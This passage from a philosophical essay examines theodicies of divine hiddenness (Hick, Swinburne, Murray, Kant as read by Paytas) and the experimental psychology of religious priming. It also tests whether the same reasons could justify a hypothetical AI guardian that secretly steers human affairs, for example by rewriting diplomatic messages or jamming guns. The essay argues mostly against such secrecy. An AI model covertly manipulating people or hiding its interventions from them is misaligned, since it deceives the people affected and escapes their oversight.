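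*A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) sets out Hick's argument in numbered steps, one of which mixes his claims about evil and hiddenness. In that step, certain kinds of evil are necessary for a relationship of love and trust between people and God because of epistemic distance. The two are connected, since distance makes people self-centred and self-centred people hurt each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another connection, from the philosopher Travis Dumsday. If God regularly stepped in to undo the results of wrongdoing, his existence would become clear, so a God with a reason to hide also has a reason to let harm happen. Both connections explain why there would be suffering if God were hidden, but they don't show that people need him to be hidden in order to learn from their suffering.

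It is also uncertain how much people learn from suffering. Psychologists used to mostly ask survivors whether they had grown, which mainly measures what survivors believe. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2019) pooled more than a hundred longitudinal studies that measured the same people repeatedly around major life events. Self-esteem, relationships and the sense of mastery tended to improve after both good and bad events. The paper found no general evidence that bad events do more for people than good ones, and no growth in spirituality or meaning. In studies with a control group, people who had not gone through the event had usually changed about as much.

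None of these outcomes is courage or honesty, so the review tests Hick's claim only indirectly, but it does count against the idea that hardship reliably improves people. Hemmingsen adds that a lot of suffering seems to work against moral growth, and Hick himself writes that the evil of Auschwitz appears to fall outside any soul-making purpose.

### Could people grow if they knew?

Trakakis (2007) argues in *An epistemically distant God?* that if God has reasons for permitting evil that we cannot understand, one would expect a loving God at least to make his existence or his love clear, so that people who suffer would know there was some reason. Trakakis then asks which freedom epistemic distance is supposed to protect. Commentators have suggested the freedom to believe that God exists, to choose between good and evil, or to enter a relationship with God. Trakakis thinks Hick means only the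 last of these, and he argues that people could have it without the distance.

In ordinary relationships, someone can know that a person exists and how admirable he is, and still want nothing to do with him. Hick would reply that God is a special case, because nobody can be neutral towards absolute goodness and so nobody who met it directly could stand back and decide. But if people are drawn to God because they see how good he is, they have a reason that they can judge for themselves, whereas the hypnotist in Hick's comparison bypasses his patient's judgement. The comparison supports a rule against implanting love, but not obviously one against letting people see a good reason for it.

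Schellenberg objects that people could grow within a relationship with a God they know about, and this objection is also stronger than Hick allows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a believer could draw on that relationship to overcome faults in her character. Hick partly agrees, writing that a sufficiently vivid awareness of God would leave no room for greed, suspicion, cruelty or the wish for power over others, because people who were sure of a boundless love would have nothing to compete for. He sees this as part of the difficulty, because people would not have had to work for their goodness. But awareness of God comes in degrees, and someone with a faint but secure belief would still have plenty of faults to overcome.

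Hick himself seems to have kept growing after an intense religious experience. At eighteen, on the top deck of a bus in Hull, he felt as though the skies had opened and light was pouring down on him. In his autobiography, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls the reality he met "irresistibly attractive". He went on to become a conscientious objector, to his father's dismay, and served with an ambulance unit in the war. Decades later, he rethought his theology after working alongside Muslims, Sikhs and Hindus.

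Hick could answer that he was nearly an adult when this happened, that he already had a self of his own, and that he still had to accept an experience he did not welcome at first. This would explain why certainty did him no harm, but not how children from devout homes who never doubt that God exists still struggle with envy and learn patience. Hick might say that these children still live at an epistemic distance, because their certainty falls far short of standing in God's presence. If so, people can have enough distance to grow without ever doubting. God could then give everybody the belief that those children have, and Hick's theodicy would no longer explain why some willing people lack it.

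### Helping one another find the truth

Richard Swinburne and Dumsday offer a different reason, which philosophers call the responsibility reply. Swinburne thinks it is good for people to have deep responsibility for each other's welfare, including the chance to help others towards belief in God, which exists only if some people do not believe yet. He also values being able to find out for oneself whether God exists. Dumsday adds, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that friends benefit from pursuing aims together, so a believer's friendship with God is better if the two of them share the work of making God known. Dustin Crummett extends the responsibility to whole communities, because how they worship and treat each other can make it easier or harder for the people near them to experience God's presence.

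The reply has an advantage over Hick's, because it does not depend on God overwhelming anyone. Its weakness is that a nonbeliever goes without God so that her neighbour can have the chance to help her, and the neighbour may not bother. It is as if a doctor left a woman ill so that her brother could learn to nurse her. Swinburne can reply that we value a world in which people depend on one another, even though some people then let others down. This is plausible where the neighbour has something to offer, but in China before it had any contact with theism, there was no believing neighbour, and people died for several centuries without any chance of being helped.

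The same difficulty is much worse for a hidden AI. The responsibility reply works only if some people know the truth and can share it. If a guardian tells nobody that it exists, nobody can help others find out, and if it works to prevent discovery, it also defeats anyone who tries to find out for themselves. People can still help each other with illness or physics, and a guardian that did everything for them would take this away. But the guardian protects that good by holding back, whether or not anyone knows it exists.

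Dumsday also suggests that God may hide from some people so that they do not neglect their friends and families by focusing only on him. This reason fits an AI better. People could easily neglect their friends and families for a machine that was always available, and wiser and more patient than any human friend. The machine could avoid this by seldom talking to anyone.

### A life after death in which growth is completed

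Hick knew that most people do not become saints before they die and that some become worse, so his theodicy needs more time than one life. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, a chapter extract from his book, Hick (1966) claims that in the end there will be no "personal life that is unperfected" and all suffering will have become part of God's purpose. He reasons that if any life were finally wasted, God would be either less than perfectly loving or less than fully in control.

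Hick distinguishes this from compensation, which would give more happiness to those who had suffered more. His heaven is one endless good that everybody shares, and he thinks an infinite good can justify any finite suffering on the way to it.

The afterlife also helps answer Schellenberg's objection that a relationship with God is worth more than anything that hiding could protect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Luke Teeninga's reply that temporarily giving up a greater good for a lesser one can produce more value overall. Someone who will live for ever loses little by spending a few decades without God, and may be better at loving him as a result.

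But Hick then has to say whether God stays hidden after death. If God shows himself and people go on growing, growth does not need a hidden God. If he stays hidden, those who longed for him on earth will go on longing, perhaps for a very long time. Hick says that we do not know what "further scenes" of soul-making there may be. He might hold that distance matters most at the beginning, until people have become selves who can meet God without being overwhelmed. This reply is reasonable, and it means that God's hiding ends, as it does in Hick's parable when both travellers turn the last corner.

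### A teacher who keeps back the answers

Most of Hick's argument for epistemic distance does not apply to an AI guardian. People do not owe it their existence. It is not present everywhere, so it can keep its distance in the ordinary sense, by staying out of their homes and not answering their messages. It also does not need their love, so it has no reason to worry that the love might be inauthentic. The remaining argument is psychological, that people may stop trying to solve their problems if they know that something vastly more capable could solve them.

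A mathematics teacher knows the answer to every exercise she sets, and her pupils know that she knows. They learn because she doesn't tell them the answers. If she pretended that nobody had ever solved the exercises, some pupils might find them more exciting, but they wouldn't need the pretence to learn algebra. An AI guardian could be equally frank and say that it knows how to build a fusion reactor but is leaving the problem to human engineers.

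The comparison with a teacher who withholds the solution to an equation is weaker when lives are at stake. A guardian that openly withheld a cure would have to refuse the parents of a dying child, and many people would hate it for that. Dumsday suggests that God may hide from some people partly to prevent this kind of resentment. Hiding would let the guardian avoid refusing the parents, but it would not help the child. An open refusal would be better for the parents, since they could at least argue with it, and a guardian unwilling to refuse them openly should probably give them the cure.

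Known protection does threaten one part of character, courage. Andrew Cullison argues that if everyone were certain of a just God, nobody could give up her life for another while believing that she was losing everything, because she would expect God to make it up to her. A known guardian might have a similar effect by rescuing people. Somebody who runs into a burning house, sure that a machine will pull her out, is not being very brave. A guardian that doesn't rescue people from fires can tell them so without threatening their courage. It has a reason for secrecy only if it intends to rescue people and also wants them to act as if it would not.

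### A climber with a rope she cannot see

A climber may be attached, without knowing it, to a rope too fine to feel. She has climbed the cliff herself if the rope never takes her weight, but not if it holds her at the hardest move, even if she believes she has. She is brave in both cases because she thinks she might fall.

Secret help leaves courage intact, because courage depends mostly on what a person believes and decides. But it can undermine achievement, which depends on what actually happened. A climber on an ordinary rope can feel when it takes her weight and try the move again. With the hidden rope, she cannot tell which climbs she made on her own.

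Some kinds of help take more from people than others. Hemmingsen raises a related problem about social progress. Suppose that moral growth runs from 0 to 100 and that a better society lets everyone start at 10. If this unearned head start makes their later virtue less valuable, Hick ought to oppose social progress. If it doesn't, it is unclear why God did not start everyone just short of 100.

A head start seems harmless, at least for achievements. We do not think less of a surgeon's skill because she grew up with clean water and good schools. A guardian that deflects an asteroid gives people a similar head start, since they survive and still do their own work. Their achievements would be theirs whether or not they knew about the asteroid.

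It is different when the guardian does part of the work. An inventor who wakes up with an idea from Tegmark's protector god still has to recognize that it is good, test it and build the invention, and she deserves credit for that. But if a colleague had given her the idea, she would have shared the credit with him. With the guardian hidden, she takes all of it through no fault of her own, and her belief about what she has done is partly false.

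Sometimes a guardian's hidden help leaves hardly anything of the achievement. Suppose two hostile governments make peace because a guardian has been secretly rewriting their messages to sound more conciliatory. Each side now trusts the other because of words the other never wrote. Neither has learned to negotiate, and their trust is uncomfortably close to that of the hypnotist's patient.

Secret help can also prevent growth altogether. If a guardian secretly props up a careless engineer's bridges, she does not find out that she is careless. If she knew about the props, she could at least ask how often they had been needed. Hick's own account counts against such a guardian. His God makes a world that runs impartially on its own laws, so that choices have real consequences. A protector that secretly changes those consequences takes away part of what people were supposed to learn from.

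### What is left without an afterlife

An AI in our world cannot promise what Hick's God promises. If Tegmark's protector god lets a child drown in a flood to avoid detection, her character doesn't grow, and she has no later life in which it could. Her parents may become more compassionate, but Hick would not think that enough, because he requires every life to be perfected and not just the lives of survivors. (Cannon's superintelligence might be able to continue the lives of people who die in the worlds it computes. A machine that people built would have nothing to work from in the case of most of the dead.)

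The hiding would not end either. People who die under a concealed guardian never find out that it was there, what it allowed, or why. Without an infinite good to offset the harm, a defender has to weigh the growth of some people against the losses of others, some of whom gain nothing.

The defender could propose a guardian that prevents disasters that crush people but leaves difficulties they can learn from. This would be kinder than the world Hick has to defend, and it would need no afterlife. But the guardian would have to judge whether each person could bear each trouble, and act on millions of these judgements without anyone noticing. Protecting people better would mean secretly arranging more of their lives.

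### The four questions

Hick thinks God hides so that people can be independent and come to him freely. Hick also wants people to earn their virtue, but God could make the world hard enough for that without hiding.

If direct awareness of God left no room for a self, God's hiding would protect it. We can't test whether it does. The nearest cases are people who are certain of God, and they seem to grow much as others do. An AI guardian that secretly rescues people protects their courage by hiding, but hiding also takes something away from their achievements and gives them less chance to learn from their mistakes.

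An open guardian could achieve most of this good by holding back, as a teacher does. But if people knew it would reliably rescue them, they would not be as brave as if they thought nobody was coming. Secrecy has a real advantage here, though it seems small when weighed against the deception.

For Hick's reason to hold in full, the guardian must be an infinite creator who is present everywhere, wants people's love and can complete their growth after they die. No AI in our world would meet these conditions. The condition for an AI that hid to protect people's courage is more modest. It would have to be so willing to save people that they would rely on it if they knew about it.

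## A God whose evident presence would leave no free moral choice

Immanuel Kant thought that if people knew for certain that God exists, they would behave perfectly and deserve no credit for it. He says so near the end of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), in a passage that *Of Providence and Puppet Shows* (Paytas 2019) quotes at length.

Kant describes moral life as a struggle. People feel what they want before they consider what they ought to do, and they slowly become morally strong by resisting their wants, with some defeats. If they could prove that God exists, they would no longer need to struggle. Kant writes that "God and eternity with their awful majesty would stand unceasingly before our eyes", because a proof makes us as certain as seeing does. Nobody would then break the moral law, but most people would obey it from fear, a few from hope and nobody from duty. Kant holds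 that only actions done from duty have moral worth. He compares the result to a puppet show in which the figures make the right gestures but have no life.

Kant claims that people who knew God would never do wrong, but also that they would never do right for its own sake. Most later writers have developed only the first claim. It leads to the coercion argument, that an evident God would make wrongdoing so plainly imprudent that moral choice would not be free. On this view God hides so that people can still be tempted. Hick gives a different reason, which is that God keeps his distance so that people can become independent persons.

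### Why good people need temptation

Swinburne thinks it is good in itself that people can choose between right and wrong, and that they have a real choice only if something tempts them to do wrong. As Paytas reports the argument, decisive evidence for a just and all-powerful God would make it obvious to people that wrongdoing is against their interests in the long run. Their desires to please God and to escape punishment would outweigh any temptation. A shop assistant who was sure that God was watching the till would not even consider stealing from it.

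God could restore the balance by giving people stronger temptations. If the assistant were greedy enough, she might waver even if God's presence were evident. Swinburne assumes that God would not change basic human desires in this way, which seems fair. People greedy enough to be tempted despite a fear of hell would be dangerous to others, especially when they weren't thinking about hell.

### When a threat is coercive

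The philosopher Michael Murray worked out the argument in more detail in "Coercion and the Hiddenness of God" (1993). His model of coercion is a mugger who sticks a gun in his back and demands his money. *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance* (Lovering, 2004) quotes Murray's definition, which is roughly that a threat coerces someone when it gives her a desire so compelling that she cannot reasonably do anything except comply. Murray calls the alternatives "ineligible". He could physically refuse to hand over his wallet, but refusing would not be reasonable.

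Many threats are too weak to do this. A lecture on the philosophy of religion from Biblical eLearning goes through the factors that Murray thinks matter:

- **Threat strength** is how harmful the threatened person thinks the consequences would be.
- **Threat imminence** is how far she expects them to follow. It has a probabilistic side (how likely they are), a temporal side (how soon they would come) and an epistemic side (how clear and unambiguous the threat is).
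- **Wantonness** is how far she disregards her own well-being when someone threatens her.

A mugger's threat to crease his victim's shirt would be too mild to make most people hand over much money, and a threat to come back with a gun in forty years would be too distant. Even if the mugger had the gun in his hand, a reckless enough victim might fight him.

Murray then asks which of these factors God could adjust to leave people free. Traditional Christianity fixes the strength of the threat, which is eternal damnation. It also fixes the probability, since God would not forget or fail to carry out the punishment. The punishment comes only after death, but Murray doubts that delay can make up for a penalty of that size. God could make people more reckless, but then he would be shaping the characters he wants them to shape for themselves. The only factor left to adjust is how clearly people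 perceive the threat, so God keeps his existence unclear. Murray's argument requires only that many people, not everyone, would lose their freedom if God's existence were evident.

One might object that governments routinely threaten people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that coercion is usually thought to reduce people's freedom and responsibility, but that few writers consider it always unjustified, since no society could function without some of it. The law threatens thieves with prison, and nobody proposes hiding the police to give people better reasons for being honest. Murray can reply that thieves have a good chance of getting away and that prison sentences end. His argument therefore depends on the size and certainty of God's threat, which are easier to judge with numbers.

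### A gain of 10 and a penalty of 1,000

Suppose that a wrong act would gain someone 10, in whatever units measure what she cares about, and that the penalty is 1,000. Let *c* be her credence, or degree of confidence, that the penalty will follow. She keeps the gain either way, so the expected value of the act is

10 − 1,000*c*.

This is negative when her credence *c* is above 1 per cent, which makes the act imprudent. Its expected value is 5 at a credence of half a per cent, −90 at 10 per cent, and −490 for an agnostic who thinks the penalty as likely as not. To make the act tempting to a prudent person, God would have to keep her credence below 1 per cent. The ambiguous world that Hick describes would not do this, because ambiguous evidence should leave most people's credence far above that level.

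Delay helps somewhat. If she discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and the penalty comes in forty years, its present value to her is about 142, and the threshold rises to about 7 per cent.

But Murray is talking about damnation, which is supposed to be infinitely bad. If we replace 1,000 with an infinite penalty, any credence above zero makes the expected value infinitely negative. A woman who thinks there is one chance in a billion that God will damn her for stealing has the same prudential reason not to steal as a woman who is certain of it. God cannot remove this reason by making himself harder to detect, unless people become absolutely sure that he is not there. So hiding can't help through expected value, and it can help only through psychology. (Someone who discounts the future may treat even endless punishment as a finite loss, but that is also a fact about her psychology.)

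People don't feel threats in proportion to expected losses. A smoker may be as sure as her doctor that cigarettes kill and still light one. A photograph of a diseased lung on the packet might stop her, even though she learns nothing from it. Murray's epistemic imminence makes the most sense as this kind of vividness. An evident God would make the threat of punishment vivid, as the photograph does for the risk of smoking, while people who believe in a hidden God could rarely think about the threat, as the smoker rarely thinks about a statistic.

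This helps Murray, but it doesn't fit his definition of coercion, which depends on what a person can *reasonably* choose. If "reasonably" means "prudently", nobody who even slightly suspects that hell exists can reasonably risk it, and a hidden God coerces anyone with that suspicion as much as an evident God would. So Murray has to mean what people can bring themselves to do when they feel a threat strongly, and we have some evidence about that.

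### Believers who sin anyway

The apostle Paul had little doubt that God exists, yet he complained in his letter to the Romans that he kept doing the evil he did not want to do. Schellenberg uses such cases against the coercion argument, and Paytas considers this Schellenberg's strongest reply. Swinburne concedes that believers like Paul can commit venial (minor) sins, but he denies that they can commit mortal (grave) ones. Schellenberg points out that this concedes a lot, since someone who can lie, gossip and neglect her parents has plenty of moral choices left. Swinburne may have to concede mortal sins too, since medieval Europe had many murderers when hardly anyone seems to have doubted God's existence.

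A defender can answer that Paul had faith, while Kant was writing about knowledge. Paytas grants that knowledge might rule out sin where faith doesn't, though he still counts the believers as substantial evidence against the argument. Nobody has observed how people behave when they have proof of God, but Schellenberg's argument requires only that willing people believe. If Paul could sin despite his firm belief, God could give everyone equally firm belief and they could still sin. The coercion argument therefore gives God a reason not to appear in overwhelming glory, but no reason to leave anyone an atheist.

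### A God who threatens nobody

Murray's argument also depends on people connecting God's existence with hell, and they might not. The Kant scholar Eric Watkins questions how far knowledge of God would make people think of eternal threats and promises. God could reveal himself without saying what happens after death, or he could tell people that nobody will be damned. Hick believed that God will eventually perfect every life, so on his view the fear of damnation can hardly be God's reason for hiding.

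Lovering argues that a just God would not damn anyone forever. Many theists and atheists think that even a life of total disobedience doesn't deserve infinite punishment. If God never commands injustice, as Murray would presumably say, he should not commit it either, and people who understood this would have less to fear.

Murray has a partial answer. He thinks the fear of missing a very great good could also compel people, so even without a hell, an evident God might compel them by offering heaven only to the obedient. But God could instead offer heaven to everybody, or give people time after death to become fit for it. Theists who think justice requires reward and punishment will object to this, but they then have to explain why God's justice matters so much that he would rather leave people ignorant of him than relax it.

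According to Lovering, people could also reasonably disobey a God who did threaten them. They might refuse a command to stone an adulterer and accept damnation for it. Similarly, a slave may reasonably resist his owner and risk death, even if the owner orders him to do only good things. And since God told Abraham to kill his son without meaning him to do it, a person might reasonably wonder whether other commands are tests.

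These examples show that an infinite penalty needn't settle every choice. But most of them are about people who defy God on principle. Murray is worried about ordinary temptation, where someone knows that an act such as theft is wrong but wants the profit, and hardly anyone would accept hell for that profit.

### Smith, Jones and the moral nihilist

Lovering's main objection is that God's hiding destroys some people's moral character too. He imagines a man, Smith, who always does the right thing but, through no fault of his own, believes his actions are morally neutral. Lovering thinks Smith does not become a better person this way, because he never intends to do good. He also thinks that Jones, who does wrong under the same false belief, does not become a worse person.

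Someone who finds no sign of God may sincerely conclude that, without God, nothing is right or wrong. She is then in the same position as Smith and Jones. If God had shown himself, she would have known that her choices mattered and could have developed moral character through them. So people lose that chance whether God hides or not. Since Murray holds that we do have it, Lovering concludes that there is no such God.

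Lovering claims too much. Murray says only that some people would lose their freedom if God were evident, and Lovering shows at most that some people lose their moral character because God is hidden. These may be different people, and most of us could be in neither group. God would then have to choose between two imperfect arrangements, and could without contradiction pick the one that harms fewer people.

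The account of character is also too strict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and most readers think better of him for it. A moral nihilist who sits up all night with a sick neighbour because the neighbour is frightened seems to be growing kinder. Still, Lovering is right that Murray considers only how hiding protects moral character. Anyone who defends hiding on that ground also has to ask how many people's characters it damages.

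### The man who could refuse the prince

Paytas accepts Schellenberg's point about believers but thinks Kant had a better argument. On his reading, Kant's central claim is that people who knew God would never see doing right as a real sacrifice. They might still give in to temptation, but whenever they did the right thing, they would expect a just God to compensate them.

Kant's example of the gallows shows why this matters. A man claims he cannot resist his lust, but admits that he would resist it if he were going to be hanged immediately afterwards, because he wants to live even more. Now suppose a prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an innocent man. He can't be sure what he would do, but he has to admit that he *could* refuse. He discovers that he can act against even his strongest desire, simply because he ought to. For Kant, this is how people find out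 that they are free and come to respect morality as something higher than their own happiness.

Paytas turns this into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can develop virtue only if they have experienced a conflict between self-interest and the moral law.
2. If God revealed himself, nobody would experience this conflict.
3. So if God revealed himself, nobody could develop virtue.
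4. Without the possibility of virtue, human existence would be meaningless.
5. A perfectly rational God would not choose to make human existence meaningless.
6. So God's hiding is consistent with his perfect rationality.

He had already defended this reading for Kant specialists in *God’s Awful Majesty Before Our Eyes* (2017). It makes sense of Kant's view that moral growth goes on after death, when people may well know God, because they need the experience of conflict only to get started. (Paytas adds that some people need to go on struggling for longer, which is why God doesn't reveal himself to every adult who has had the experience.)

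The argument also withstands some objections to the usual version. According to *Kant on the Wise Adaptation of Our Cognitive Faculties*, Watkins's main objection is that Kant himself seems to think people can always act from duty, whatever their inclinations. Schellenberg similarly argues that even people who could not do wrong could learn to do right for the right reason. Paytas allows that someone can act from duty on an occasion when doing her duty also benefits her, but he doubts that she could learn to do so if, as far as she could tell, doing her duty had always benefited her.

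But the second premise is hard to believe. A woman who has been sure since childhood that God compensates every sacrifice expects to get back whatever she gives up. Many saints were just as sure, so either they were not virtuous or such certainty does not prevent virtue, in which case it is hard to see why knowledge would. Paytas distinguishes knowledge from a faith that rests on moral grounds, but a woman with either would expect the same compensation. The man in Kant's example learns that he is free by considering what he would do if threatened with execution, without actually being threatened. Someone who knew God could similarly ask herself what she would do if God did not compensate her. The premise also holds only for a God who does compensate people, since doing right could require as much sacrifice as ever if he openly declined to.

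### What an AI could openly renounce

Murray's God can't drop the threat of punishment because it is part of Christian tradition. No such tradition binds an AI, so it could announce that it will never punish anyone and leave crime to human courts. A theist might say that God has the authority to back his commands with threats because he made us. Lovering replies that making a person does not by itself give someone authority over her, since parents don't gain it merely by conceiving a child, and a bioengineer wouldn't gain it by cloning one. An AI didn't even make us, so by renouncing punishment it would not give up anything it had a right to.

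People would have to believe the promise. An AI cannot impose an infinite penalty unless it can keep someone alive for ever, so the finite version of the example applies, and people's credence in punishment would have to fall below 1 per cent before prudence stopped forbidding the act. This is a lot to ask of a new machine that could break its word with impunity. It would be less to ask after fifty years in which it had punished nobody. (The mere power to punish at will may be objectionable even if the AI never uses it, and political philosophers discuss this under the name of domination.)

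Even without fear of punishment, people might want to please a wise and kind AI, much as pupils work harder for a teacher they admire. Swinburne thinks the wish to please God would influence people as well as the fear of him. Kant would not count this as acting from duty, but it isn't coercion, since the pupils can still choose to cheat. The AI could reduce the effect by never praising or blaming anyone, or by not letting people know when it was watching. Psychologists have tried to measure how such a watcher affects behaviour through experiments in which people are reminded of God.

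Someone who wants to please a watcher also has more room for moral choice when the watcher is a machine. Someone who knows that God is perfectly good can take his approval as a sure sign that she has done right. An AI might approve of the wrong thing, so she might have to disappoint it to do right.

If the AI stopped serious wrongs before they happened, its known presence would also limit people's choices, even if it threatened no one. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, distinguishes coercion, which uses a threat to make an alternative ineligible but leaves the victim to choose, from compulsion, which makes the alternative impossible. A man who knows that the AI will jam his gun need not fear it, but he can't commit the murder or even seriously decide to, any more than he can decide to walk to the moon. The AI can't renounce this effect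 as it renounces punishment, because stopping murders is part of protecting people.

### A vault with a hidden lock

This seems to be the best case for secrecy. If nobody knew about the guardian, the man could still weigh whether to kill, and he might decide against it for good reasons.

Suppose a bank clerk works next to a vault with a time lock. If she can see the lock, she never considers robbing the vault, and she deserves no credit for leaving the money alone. If the bank hides the lock behind an ordinary door, she may be tempted and decide to stay honest, or she may decide to steal, pull the handle and conclude that the door is stuck. In either case, she could not have taken the money. As for the money, hiding the lock gave her only the feeling that she was free to take it. John Locke described a man who happily stays in a room without knowing that it is locked. Locke said that the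 man stays willingly but is not free to leave.

A secret guardian that prevents murders is like the hidden lock. For Murray, morally significant freedom requires good and evil courses of action that people are able to take. When a guardian secretly jams the gun, the man cannot commit the murder, whether or not he knows why. Murray's God hides but also leaves the gun working. To preserve the same freedom, a guardian would have to let the murder happen, and so fail to protect the victim.

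A defender could reply that the clerk's decision was real even though the vault was locked. Kant would agree that her moral worth depends on her will and not on what happens to the money. On this view, a secret guardian preserves the choice to try, which is the choice that matters most. It also preserves the experience Paytas considers essential, since he requires only an *apparent* conflict between self-interest and duty, and a hidden guardian leaves that appearance intact.

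The reply is a good one, but an open guardian would leave most free moral choice intact. The clerk who can see the time lock can still overcharge a confused customer, or own up to a mistake for which her colleague is about to lose his job. If she owns up, she may lose her own job, and a guardian that prevents only murders and wars will not compensate her. So she can know all about the guardian and still feel the conflict Kant describes. Most people face moral choices like these much more often than they have to decide whether to kill someone.

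Secrecy would also limit the protection, since the guardian, like Tegmark's protector god, could stop only as many murders as it could pass off as luck. Paytas accepts a similar limit on God's protection, suggesting that belief in God would come too easily in a world without any apparently pointless suffering. In the guardian's case, this would be a strange way to respect people's freedom, because they would be free to murder only where the guardian had failed to arrange a plausible accident.

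### The four questions

Swinburne and Murray think God hides to protect people's ability to choose between right and wrong. Kant, as Paytas reads him, cares more about their chance to discover that they can do right even when it goes against their own interests.

Hiding may protect people from a paralysing fear, but only by making the threat less vivid. Doubt about the threat would not be enough, because a prudent person would avoid even a tiny risk of an infinite penalty. If a guardian prevents wrongs, hiding lets people still decide whether to attempt them, but does not leave people free to carry them out.

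God could make his presence known and still preserve most of people's moral freedom if he did not threaten anyone, and an AI could do so more easily because it has no doctrine of hell to uphold. The AI would need to earn people's trust, keep its opinions of them largely to itself and prevent only the gravest wrongs. People would then lose the choice to attempt those wrongs, and a defender of secrecy has to argue that they need that choice.

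Murray's reason applies to the guardian only if it poses a threat so great that people who saw it clearly could not bring themselves to do wrong, and only if it cannot or will not withdraw that threat. An AI could meet these conditions only if its makers had built it to punish people, which they did not have to do.

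## What people do when reminded that a god watches or protects them

Murray thinks an evident God would make the threat of punishment so vivid that many people could not bring themselves to do wrong. Psychologists can't make God evident, but they can get people to think about him for a few minutes and then see whether they share more money or take bigger risks. A defender of a hidden guardian is likely to claim that people behave differently if they know somebody is watching, and that they become careless or stop trying if they know somebody will protect them. These experiments bear on both claims.

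### Ten coins and a stranger

Some early experimenters told people that an invisible being was in the room. Three-year-olds who were told that an invisible "Princess Alice" was present were less likely to open a forbidden box. Students who were told that someone had seen the ghost of a graduate student in their testing room were less willing to cheat on a computer task.

*God Is Watching You* (Shariff and Norenzayan, 2007) describes these studies and then reports an experiment with a subtler kind of reminder, which psychologists call a prime. Shariff and Norenzayan asked half of a group of 50 students to unscramble ten short sentences, five of which contained a religious word such as "divine" or "prophet". Every student then played the dictator game, deciding how many of ten one-dollar coins, if any, to leave for a stranger. The researchers assured them that the stranger would not find out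 who they were. Students who had unscrambled the religious sentences left $4.22 on average, and the others left $1.84.

A second experiment, with 75 people from the wider community in Vancouver, gave similar results. People who unscrambled religious sentences left $4.56, those who unscrambled neutral ones left $2.56, and those whose sentences had words like "jury", "police" and "contract" left $4.44. The religious words affected atheists in the first experiment but not in the second, where Shariff and Norenzayan used a stricter definition of atheism.

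They suggested that the religious words might have made people feel that a supernatural watcher was present, or that people might associate a word like "prophet" with generosity and so act more generously without feeling watched. We can learn about known watchers from these results only if people felt watched. It is hard to tell from the secular words whether they did, because "police" might make someone think of getting caught, but "contract" probably doesn't.

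### Repeating the experiment with more people

Gomes and McCullough repeated the experiment with 650 people, after registering their plan so that they could not pick a favourable analysis later. People gave $4.28 after the religious sentences and $4.49 after the neutral ones. Shariff and Norenzayan replied that these people were unusually generous even without a religious reminder. They gave away about 45 per cent of their money, compared with 14 to 33 per cent in earlier experiments, so there was less selfishness for a reminder to reduce.

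This was a reasonable reply. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) tested it in two online experiments, where people could be almost certain of their anonymity. In total, 1,909 people completed them. People were indeed more selfish in both experiments, but the scrambled sentences still made no difference. In the first, people with a dollar to divide gave 26 cents after religious sentences and 27 cents after neutral ones. In the second, where they could also take money from the stranger, they took about 7 cents on average after religious sentences and 5 cents after neutral ones. Religious people did not respond to the hidden reminders either.

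Pooling many studies gives a less clear answer. Shariff and colleagues combined 25 experiments on religious reminders and helpful behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. The estimate fell to 0.18 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. If the amounts people gave followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.18 would mean that someone reminded of God gave more than someone who wasn't about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the reminder made no difference. Van Elk and colleagues reanalysed the same data with two other corrections. One gave a similar estimate, and the other gave an effect that they could not distinguish from zero.

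Psychologists have a similar dispute about pictures of watching eyes, which some have put near a donation box or on a computer screen to make people feel observed. In 2013, Nettle and colleagues concluded that such pictures make people more likely to give something in the dictator game but don't raise the average gift. In 2017, Northover and colleagues found no reliable effect on generosity. These pictures are a weak test of how a real watcher would affect people, since everybody knows a picture can't see.

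### Believers who think about God on purpose

Reminders seem to work better when people notice them. Billingsley and colleagues asked some participants to write for five minutes about God and their religion, and others to describe the things in their homes. Religious people gave 38 cents of their dollar after writing about God and 32 cents after writing about their homes. When people could also take money, religious people gave 5 cents on average after writing about God and took 1 cent after writing about their homes. Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but Billingsley and colleagues concluded from the two together that there is a small, reliable effect among religious people. They found no such effect among non-religious people.

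White, Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *Thinking about Karma and God reduces believers’ selfishness in anonymous dictator games*, found the same pattern in three experiments with 2,347 people. Thinking about God led believers, but not nonbelievers, to give more. Thinking about karma also made people who believed in it more generous, including some Americans with no religion. The idea that people give more because they feel watched doesn't easily explain the karma result, since most people understand karma as a law by which good and bad acts have fitting consequences, not as a being that watches them.

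The experiments also offer little evidence that people give more out of fear. Billingsley and colleagues asked Christians how well words like "angry", "punishing" and "wrathful" described God. If fear of punishment made people generous, reminders should have most affected those who saw God as wrathful. The researchers found no good evidence of this, though they had too few people in some groups to rule it out.

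An open reminder can also let people guess what the experimenters expect. Someone who has just written an essay about God and then has to decide how much to give a stranger may give more to please the experimenters. Billingsley and colleagues excluded anyone who said they had guessed, but people don't always admit it. If some participants did give more for this reason, the true effect of the reminder is even smaller than 6 cents in the dollar.

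### Skydiving with God's protection

According to Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking*, about 97 per cent of Americans who believe in the God of the Bible say he has protected them at some point. If they expect him to protect them again, they might take more risks when they think about him.

Chan, Tong and Tan, in *Taking a leap of faith*, reported three studies in which reminders of God led people to take greater risks. They suggested that the reminders gave people a stronger sense of control. Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, argued instead that people take more risks because they expect God to keep them safe.

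Kupor and colleagues had 136 people choose between two tasks, one of which paid 25 cents more but involved looking at extremely bright colours that might damage their eyes. (Both tasks were actually harmless.) Almost 96 per cent of the people who had just read about God chose the bright colours, compared with 84 per cent of those who had read about something else. The researchers also placed advertisements on a social network. An advertisement for skydiving got more clicks if it began "God knows what you're missing!" than if it began "You don't know what you're missing!" An advertisement that offered to teach people how to bribe got fewer clicks if it mentioned God. The researchers concluded that thinking about God makes people bolder about morally innocent risks and more cautious about immoral ones.

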